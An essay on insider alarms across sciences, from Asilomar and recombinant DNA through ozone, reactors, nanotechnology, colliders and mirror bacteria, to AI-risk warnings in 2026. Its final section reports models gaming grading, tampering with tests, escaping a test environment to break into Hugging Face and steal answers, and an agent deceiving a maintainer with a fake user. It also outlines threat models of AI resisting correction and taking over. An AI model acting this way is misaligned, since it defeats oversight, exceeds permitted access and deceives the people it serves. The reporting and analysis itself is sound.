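Several historians think that arguing over K-12 misses the main problem. Their complaint, which Krimsky made in an early history of the affair and Yi summarises, is that participants at Asilomar treated the new technology as a technical question about accidents and left the wider public out of decisions about its moral and social effects. Tests that fed bacteria to mice could not address fears about redesigning human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the public often connected recombinant DNA with older visions of such redesign, and quotes a 1975 New York Times report that mentioned "armies of obedient slaves".

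Critics also objected to the role of money. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* warned in 1977 that scientists stood to gain publications, prestige and business connections from moving fast, while other people would share the risks. Stanford argued that its patent on the technique would help enforce safe practice. Yi finds little sign that it did, and points out that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH rules in the race to clone insulin.

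In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright (2016) examines the rise and fall of the controls in America and Britain. Wright emphasises that much scientific uncertainty remained throughout, so the evidence alone cannot explain why governments loosened the rules when they did. In Britain, trade unions representing laboratory workers sat on the advisory committee, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from America's. After 1978 both governments worried about losing business to foreign competitors, and their policies converged again.

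Wright is probably right that commercial pressure affected when the rules were loosened, but that does not mean the loosening was unsafe. The experiments supported it, and so did the safety record of the following decades. Still, the people who distrusted the reassurances at the time had reason to, because they knew about the commercial interests before there was a safety record to judge by.

The most serious omission was deliberate misuse, which the organisers had kept off the agenda at Asilomar. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have helped the others understand that threat. At the end of the conference, a spokesman for the Soviet delegates told their colleagues that science could remain undivided in a politically divided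 world. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month later. The Soviet Union was one of its three sponsors but was secretly running a very large weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

A fuller discussion at Asilomar would hardly have stopped the programme, since a government willing to break a treaty would not have obeyed a few biologists. It might have made scientists and Western governments more suspicious, or increased the pressure for inspections, which the treaty still lacks. The voluntary restraint that worked well in American and European laboratories depended on people wanting to comply.

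In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus far more lethal. They had altered it while trying to make a contraceptive for mice, and the new version killed mice that should have survived it. Mousepox does not infect people, and nobody outside the laboratory was harmed, but this was the sort of surprise that the biologists of 1974 had feared.

The mousepox result is consistent with what the Falmouth specialists concluded. They had argued that K-12 lacked so many of the abilities needed to cause an epidemic that one more piece of DNA could not supply them all. The mousepox virus already had everything it needed to infect mice, and a single change made it worse. The danger depended much more on which organism scientists started with than on whether they had joined DNA from two species.

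The fear that ordinary gene cloning in K-12 would start an epidemic was therefore a false alarm, because the hazard was far smaller than the precautions implied. People never put a number on the hazard, so it is hard to say how far they overstated it. The alarm was justified for a much narrower set of experiments, those that alter organisms already able to cause disease. The Berg letter had covered a few of these when it mentioned antibiotic resistance and toxins, and the Asilomar report had advised against cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. But the 1976 guidelines also put heavy restrictions on shotgun experiments with animal DNA, which turned out to be safe. The participants also said little about people who might want to cause harm.

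### The anniversary of 2025

More than 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary, twice as many as in 1975. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University and one of the organisers, described three rival accounts of the original meeting. Some remember it as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless disruption of good research, and others as an elite's self-serving attempt to avoid regulation. Each account has some support in the record, since the scientists did stop voluntarily, most of the research they restricted was harmless, and many of them openly wanted to keep Congress away.

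Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, is closest to the third account. He argues that the main legacy of Asilomar was the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which may win public acquiescence for a while but has produced distrust in the long run. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, are more favourable. They think the concerns were "greatly overstated" but call the guidelines a remarkable success, because the NIH could revise them as knowledge improved. They also credit the weapons treaty with keeping the world safe from biological warfare, which seems too generous because the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme while the treaty was in force.

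People who attended the first meeting remembered excitement as well as fear. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who lectured the scientists in 1975, recalled them queueing for a payphone during breaks. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, Capron says they were mostly calling colleagues to pass on the latest advances in genetic engineering, although the meeting was supposed to be about its dangers.

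The organisers of the anniversary meeting tried to correct some of the old omissions by inviting social scientists, policymakers, artists and 60 younger researchers, and by putting biological weapons and AI on the programme. One participant, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had recently joined a call to halt work towards mirror-image life. The organisers would publish a statement only if it had at least 30 named supporters. The group working on dangerous germs wanted one that condemned biological weapons outright.

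Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, doubted that anyone could repeat what the scientists had done in 1975. Few people could do the research then, so it was possible to keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widely available, and he told NPR that the stakes are "a lot higher today".

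## Alarms raised and missed in other sciences, 1974 to 2026

The alarms over the atomic bomb and recombinant DNA are famous, so they may not be typical. A large collection of insider alarms, picked without regard to how they ended, would help, but nobody seems to have made one. The closest is *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (European Environment Agency, 2013), Hansen and Tickner's review of warnings about health and the environment.

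### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation often complain that governments act on baseless scares. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 of the critics' examples and checked each against later research. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

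Only four cases passed. American regulators had required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, held up approval of irradiated food, and encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear that a blight would return. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

Four out of 88 sounds like a very low rate, but it depends heavily on the definition. In the review's list of verdicts, 28 of the risks were real and 32 were still unsettled. Without the unsettled ones, there were four false alarms to 28 real risks, or one in eight. Another 11 cases failed to qualify because no government had acted. These include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which was certainly a false alarm in the ordinary sense. If all 11 were, the share would rise to 15 in 43, about a third. (They were not all false. One concerned the Dalkon Shield,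 a contraceptive device that injured many women.)

The authors also favoured precaution and concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Some of their verdicts look generous to the people who raised the alarm. For example, they list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts. On the other hand, the critics had gone looking for false alarms, so one would expect unusually many among their examples. The European Environment Agency's earlier volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, has the opposite slant, since all its cases are warnings that people ignored for too long, such as the first credible one about asbestos in 1898.

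The review is a good reason to distrust lists of supposedly silly scares. It is much weaker evidence about alarms raised by insiders, because few of the 88 warnings came from people developing the technology, and hardly any concerned a global catastrophe.

Swine flu is an exception on the second count. In January 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford's experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of a pandemic were clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, and four had only minor symptoms. The pandemic never came, but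 about 40 million Americans were vaccinated before the government stopped the program in December. It stopped because Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was at least five times as common among the vaccinated as among other people. The fear was reasonable in February, but storing the vaccine would have been a much better response.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would thin the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers put CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators because the gases hardly react with anything. For the same reason, CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom is unchanged after destroying an ozone molecule and goes on to destroy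 thousands more. Rowland and Molina were outsiders because they did not develop or make CFCs. The companies that made the gases disputed the warning.

The mechanism was right, but it was hard to predict how much ozone would disappear. A National Academy of Sciences committee estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of it. Another committee put the loss at more than 16% in 1979, and a third put it at only 2–4% in 1984. The estimates changed mostly because laboratories kept remeasuring the reaction rates. In 1984 a sensible reader could have concluded that the scare was fading.

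The next year, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. Nobody had predicted this. The models covered reactions between gases, but in the Antarctic winter chlorine compounds also react on the surfaces of cloud particles, forming chemicals that destroy ozone rapidly when the sun returns. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Critics still cited ozone as a false alarm in 1994, but Hansen and Tickner rightly classed it as a real risk.

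Incomplete models can understate a danger for years, even when the people who built them believe the danger is real.

### Reactor engineers before Three Mile Island

Insiders can also be too calm. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimated how often American power reactors would have accidents by working out which combinations of failures could damage a reactor and how likely each failure was. According to Hansen and Tickner, the team's estimates of the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island ranged from one in 250 to one in 25,000 for each year a reactor ran.

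That accident happened in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when American power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years. The chance of at least one such accident by then was about 80% at a rate of one in 250 reactor-years and 1.6% at one in 25,000, so the accident is evidence for the higher rate by a factor of about 50. Rasmussen's range included the right answer, but it was so wide that an accident by then could be either likely or very unlikely, and the industry behaved as if the lower figures were correct.

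At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had allowed for simple slips, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position, so Hansen and Tickner go too far when they write that its estimates left out human error. But it is much harder to estimate the probability that trained people will misunderstand what is happening.

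In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and came to no harm. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, and asked for clearer instructions to operators. The company still had not sent them when the accident happened 13 months later. The engineer was right about the mechanism, and the cheap remedy he proposed would probably have worked. Little radiation escaped, so the harm was mostly to the reactor and the industry. The later accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima were far worse.

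The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, whose argument Hansen and Tickner summarise, gives a general reason to expect risk estimates to be too low. Nobody can identify every hazard in a complicated system, and assessors usually treat the hazards they miss as having zero risk. Forgetting a safeguard would make the estimate too high, but designers seldom forget their own safeguards.

### Nanotechnology

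In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described future machines that would build things molecule by molecule, some of which might copy themselves. If one machine made a copy every 1,000 seconds, and its copies did the same, there would be nearly 70 billion machines in ten hours. Drexler warned that such machines might escape and consume the living world, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". He was an unusual insider, a leading theorist of a technology that nobody had built. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that such machines were impossible because atoms would stick to any tool small enough to handle them.

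In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, Drexler partly retreated from his warning, arguing that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. A small factory with its machinery fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient, and could not spread out of control. Somebody would have to build a runaway machine on purpose, and Drexler and Phoenix were more worried about new weapons. Their argument removed the main reason to expect grey goo by accident, though it did not show that grey goo was impossible.

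Most people in nanotechnology worked on other things, such as tiny particles for coatings, electronics and medicines. For *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked 1,015 American adults and 363 of the country's most cited nanotechnology researchers identically worded questions. The public worried more about five of the seven risks: loss of privacy, terrorism, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. The researchers worried more about pollution and new health problems. Only about one in 20 researchers and one in 10 members of the public thought "nanobots" were a risk, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's research programme.

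This is a rare measurement of insiders worrying more than the public, but their worry was mild. The worried researchers were a minority, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Survey reports perceptions of nanotech impact by public, scientists* (2007). Scheufele told Nanowerk (2007) that the scientists were not saying there were problems, only "we don't know", because nobody had done the research. *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007), a smaller Swiss comparison, found that the public was more concerned than the experts. It covered 375 lay people and only 46 experts, whom the researchers had not chosen at random, so the American survey is better evidence about American scientists. Neither survey required anyone to estimate how likely a disaster was.

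The researchers' concern turned out to be reasonable. Some long, stiff carbon nanotubes act somewhat like asbestos in animals, and in 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Most nanomaterials have not caused similar harm.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, by contrast, people outside the field were worried while physicists were calm. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together, and newspapers reported that it might destroy the Earth. People feared it would make a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself.

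The laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to investigate. They had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not form, but they also looked for evidence that did not depend on the theory. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. According to AI Impacts, this put the upper limit on the chance of disaster between one in 100,000 and two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, based their limit on observations of exploding stars. If collisions in space made dangerous strangelets, some would fall into stars and destroy them, so astronomers would see more explosions than they do. That gave a limit of two in 100 million, which the CERN group called "safe and stringent".

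The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. With six billion people alive, a two-in-100-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent wrote that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people, for instance by radiation. He drew on the usual rules for radiation to propose an annual risk limit of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), or one in ten billion trillion (10⁻²²) if future generations count. He also wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on the acceptable risk well beforehand.

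By the same arithmetic, Brookhaven's limits allow anything from about 0.1 to 60,000 expected deaths. These figures reflect the highest risk that the astronomical evidence alone could not rule out, and the physicists thought the true risk was much lower or zero. But Kent was right that such limits do not settle whether an experiment is acceptable. The Brookhaven group called its limits "a comfortable margin of error" in a first version, but declined in the final version to say what risk would be acceptable.

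The collider has done no harm in about 25 years of operation, but that would be very likely even if the risk were one in 100,000. The theory and the Moon's survival are much better reasons to call this a false alarm.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions that are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had been trying to make a mirror bacterium, warned in *Science* that nobody should make one.

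Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces how scientists changed their minds about mirror life. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose bold projects to the US National Science Foundation. They settled on mirror bacteria, which might help to make long-lasting drugs. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute. No immunologist or specialist in infectious disease was there. Chemists had briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, but biologists had not pursued it. The foundation awarded $3 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

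The alarm began with Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who was studying biological threats with money from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he took his worries about mirror life to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him. A larger group then tried to disprove the danger. It included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant and was embarrassed not to have seen the problem first.

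*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that a mirror bacterium that got through the skin or gut might multiply unchecked. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the pieces that immune cells display to one another and do not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would have trouble finding food because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but some have no handedness, and *E. coli* can grow on those alone.

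The authors wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, but they did not claim that this would happen. They wrote that mirror life was probably at least a decade away. They opposed making even a version weakened for safety, because someone could later remove the safeguards. They wanted no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, which are useful and cannot reproduce.

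In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, the biologists Adamala and Glass say they had been looking forward to the success of the research they now wanted to stop. Giving up one's own project is better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter, though sincere people can still be wrong. The field as a whole gave up little, since the two also say that very few laboratories were interested and that chemists can already make mirror drugs in other ways.

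Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, thinks they are. He argues in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete and survive poorly. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He wants to keep developing mirror ribosomes, the cell's machinery for making proteins, because they could produce medicines. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks a living mirror cell would be fairly easy to make once mirror ribosomes exist.

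Other sceptics note that some sugars already occur in both mirror forms, even on germs, and that the immune system recognises both. This is the most useful objection, because most of the danger depends on whether the immune system can recognise mirror organisms, and biologists can test that with isolated molecules. If the immune system coped well with mirror molecules, much of the case for a catastrophe would no longer hold, though such tests could not show how a whole organism would fare in a forest or an ocean.

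Mirror life doesn't exist yet, but the warning about it has already drawn responses from scientists, funders and international bodies. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) describes the debate over mirror life at the 2025 Asilomar meeting. According to Think Global Health, many participants signed a statement that nobody should create it unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that the risks are not severe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and the Sloan Foundation, an American research funder, said it would not fund such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a brief on the risks.

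None of this binds a government or a determined laboratory. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges American officials to start on laws and treaties now because both take so long. The scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) puts the technology perhaps 10 to 30 years away. If everyone complies, nobody will find out for certain whether the alarm was justified.

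| Alarm | Who raised it | How soon anyone could test it | Verdict by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and ozone, 1974 | University chemists outside the industry | 11 years | Right; models missed the Antarctic hole |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Government flu experts | Within a year | False alarm, though reasonable at first |
| Stuck reactor valve, 1978 | An engineer at the manufacturer | 13 months | Right, but the company did not act in time |
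| Self-replicating machines, 1986 | A theorist of the technology | Not yet | Untested; Drexler later played it down |
| Colliders, 1999 | Members of the public | At once, from cosmic rays | False alarm |
| Health effects of nanomaterials, by 2007 | A minority of researchers in the field | A few years, in animals | Partly right, for a few materials |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | A biosecurity researcher, then would-be builders | Partly now, with isolated molecules | Unsettled |

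## The alarm among AI researchers, 1951 to December 2026

Biologists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them, and computer scientists began to worry about intelligent machines even further in advance. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

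Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who studied automatic control, warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine may act too fast for people to step in, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, replied that machines have no will of their own. This did not really answer Wiener, who was worried about machines that pursue exactly the goals people give them.

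In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of an "intelligence explosion". He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable one. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his idea is central to the alarm of 2026.

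### The warnings of 2023

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the methods for training neural networks, the programs behind nearly all modern AI. He left Google in May 2023, at 75, so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did.

Four weeks later, Hinton and hundreds of other scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit. They wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that the signatories included the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement contained no probability, date or specific request, so someone who put the risk at 1%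 could sign it as easily as someone who put it at 50%.

A statement in October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Most of the signers came from outside AI research. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates as well as politicians and religious leaders.

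### How people might lose control

The researchers' main fear stems from how companies train AI. After a model has learned from an enormous amount of text, its developers set it tasks, score its attempts and adjust it so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's ratings of the model's answers. Paul Christiano, who helped invent this method at OpenAI, is now one of the most prominent people warning about AI.

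A score is only a stand-in for what people want, so a confident wrong answer may get the same rating as a correct one. If developers score a program by whether it passes certain tests, a model can fix the program or tamper with the tests. Both earn the same reward unless the grader notices the tampering, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people checking them. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that, for this reason, Hinton and Christiano consider human feedback a temporary fix.

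Models already game their grading. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an AI start-up, to steal the test answers, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Christiano cited a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site, then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

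These models were trying to complete tasks people had set them. The researchers worry about what would happen if far more capable systems treated people as obstacles in the same way.

They also expect AI to speed up its own development. In June, Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. It warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, people have less time to find faults, and a faulty model may help train its successor.

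The last step is losing control. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody can switch the system off or change the goal. A capable enough system might therefore resist correction, or behave well until it could resist successfully. Tests may not reveal this, because models can often detect when they are being tested. Hinton compares the problem to asking a five-year-old to supervise a tough adult.

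The evidence is strongest for the early steps. Models game their grading, and AI writes much of the companies' code. A sharp acceleration of AI research is still a prediction. The claim that cheating on tests will develop into successful resistance to human control is a bolder prediction, because breaking into a company to steal test answers takes far less power than overcoming a government.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

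On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve too fast for people to understand or control the results. They added that society might need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

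The signatories therefore asked the American government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Those tools would have to include a way for each side to check that the others had slowed down.

They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but were concerned about how the technology was advancing.

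In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the first day. It had 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

Many of the signatories were very senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The signatories also included a recruiter and several people in sales, so not all of them were insiders in the sense of doing research or development.

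The signatories who added comments held different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down in case it became so. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Alex Zhao of OpenAI feared that competition with China would lead to reckless risks, and mentioned the physicists who went ahead with the first atomic test despite the fear of igniting the atmosphere.

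The statement is good evidence that senior people at rival companies wanted a way to slow down, but weak evidence of how likely they thought a catastrophe was, because they could sign without thinking one likely.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One of the signatories was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who worked on the first stage of training models. On 8 September he announced on the social network X that he had resigned. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before Anthropic, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

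His complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding by themselves whether to develop such powerful systems. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but expected the race to force companies to cut corners. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify continuing.

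Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, but colleagues who knew more about its safety work supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

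Hubinger's "next decade" most naturally means by about 2036. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) changes it to "this decade", which would be a much more alarming estimate. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, did suggest an earlier date. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

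Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Grech (2026) summarises in *Dario Is Right*. In July he had asked only for the means to slow down, but now he wanted the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He proposed employee-level access for outside evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement that included China. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, he also warned that large groups of rogue agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months.

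Within hours, Altman agreed about pacing and promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right." But a senior Pentagon official dismissed the extinction warning as a "doom loop", according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). President Trump said slowing down would give China an advantage and called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy".

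### The Hinton Lectures

Christiano gave the most alarming forecast in November, when he spoke on three consecutive evenings in Toronto at a lecture series Hinton hosts. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years.

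Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would reduce the risk by slowing development, but thought it would still be exceptionally high.

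Hinton gave no figure in his introduction. He said that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thought that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to control it.

A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board. He had changed his mind partly because of the speed of recent progress, including hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month.

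Christiano wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security was better, which he thought would take months, perhaps as long as a year. He argued that a company might later need to slow down for safety, and a rival that had stolen its models or methods could then race ahead. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano admitted few people share this view. His demand is much stronger than the one in "Pacing the Frontier".

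### Comparing the estimates

| Who | When | Event | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, to the BBC | December 2024 | AI leads to human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Above 10% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | About 50% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

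These figures are hard to compare because they refer to different events over different periods. Christiano's is for a takeover, which some or most people could survive, while Hubinger's is a minimum for the chance that everyone dies. Spread evenly, Christiano's 50% over three years is about 21% a year, and Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. Because the events differ, these rates don't show that Christiano thinks the danger is 20 times as great as Hubinger does.

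Christiano's two figures are consistent. The coin flip is his estimate if companies continue at full speed, while his 10% includes the chance that they slow down. He told Patel that without serious precautions the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10%, which fits a figure of about 21%.

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

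### Those who think the danger is smaller

Several AI safety researchers left their companies with public warnings in February 2026. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported at the time that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage to society. The article gave no figures and appeared before that summer's break-ins. Some insiders remained fairly optimistic even after the break-ins. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta who signed "Pacing the Frontier", thought that good outcomes were the most likely but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to prepare for.

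Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, has long dismissed the fear of extinction. He argues that language models cannot plan or understand the physical world well enough to become generally intelligent, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. AI's many mathematical results in 2026 have weakened his first argument, at least about reasoning. His second is true but does not remove the danger, because a system could resist correction simply to finish a task.

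Security experts have a more practical objection. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". People have spent decades learning to keep intruders out of computers, so if the immediate problem is AI agents getting into systems they should not touch, better security may be easier to achieve than alignment. Dinaburg did not claim that this would solve the larger problem, and he declined to predict the future.

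The Hugging Face breach partly supports this view. The start-up detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own test. But existing defences developed against human attackers, who have to sleep, as Hall points out. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, warned that thousands of agents working together would eventually find a way in.

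Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents has also changed. In July it mainly blamed how its staff had run the tests, which they had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it put more emphasis on the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. Both explanations can be true, since an open connection gives a model the opportunity to break into something but does not make it do so. Better security would remove many such opportunities, but would probably work less well against systems better than people at finding new ones.

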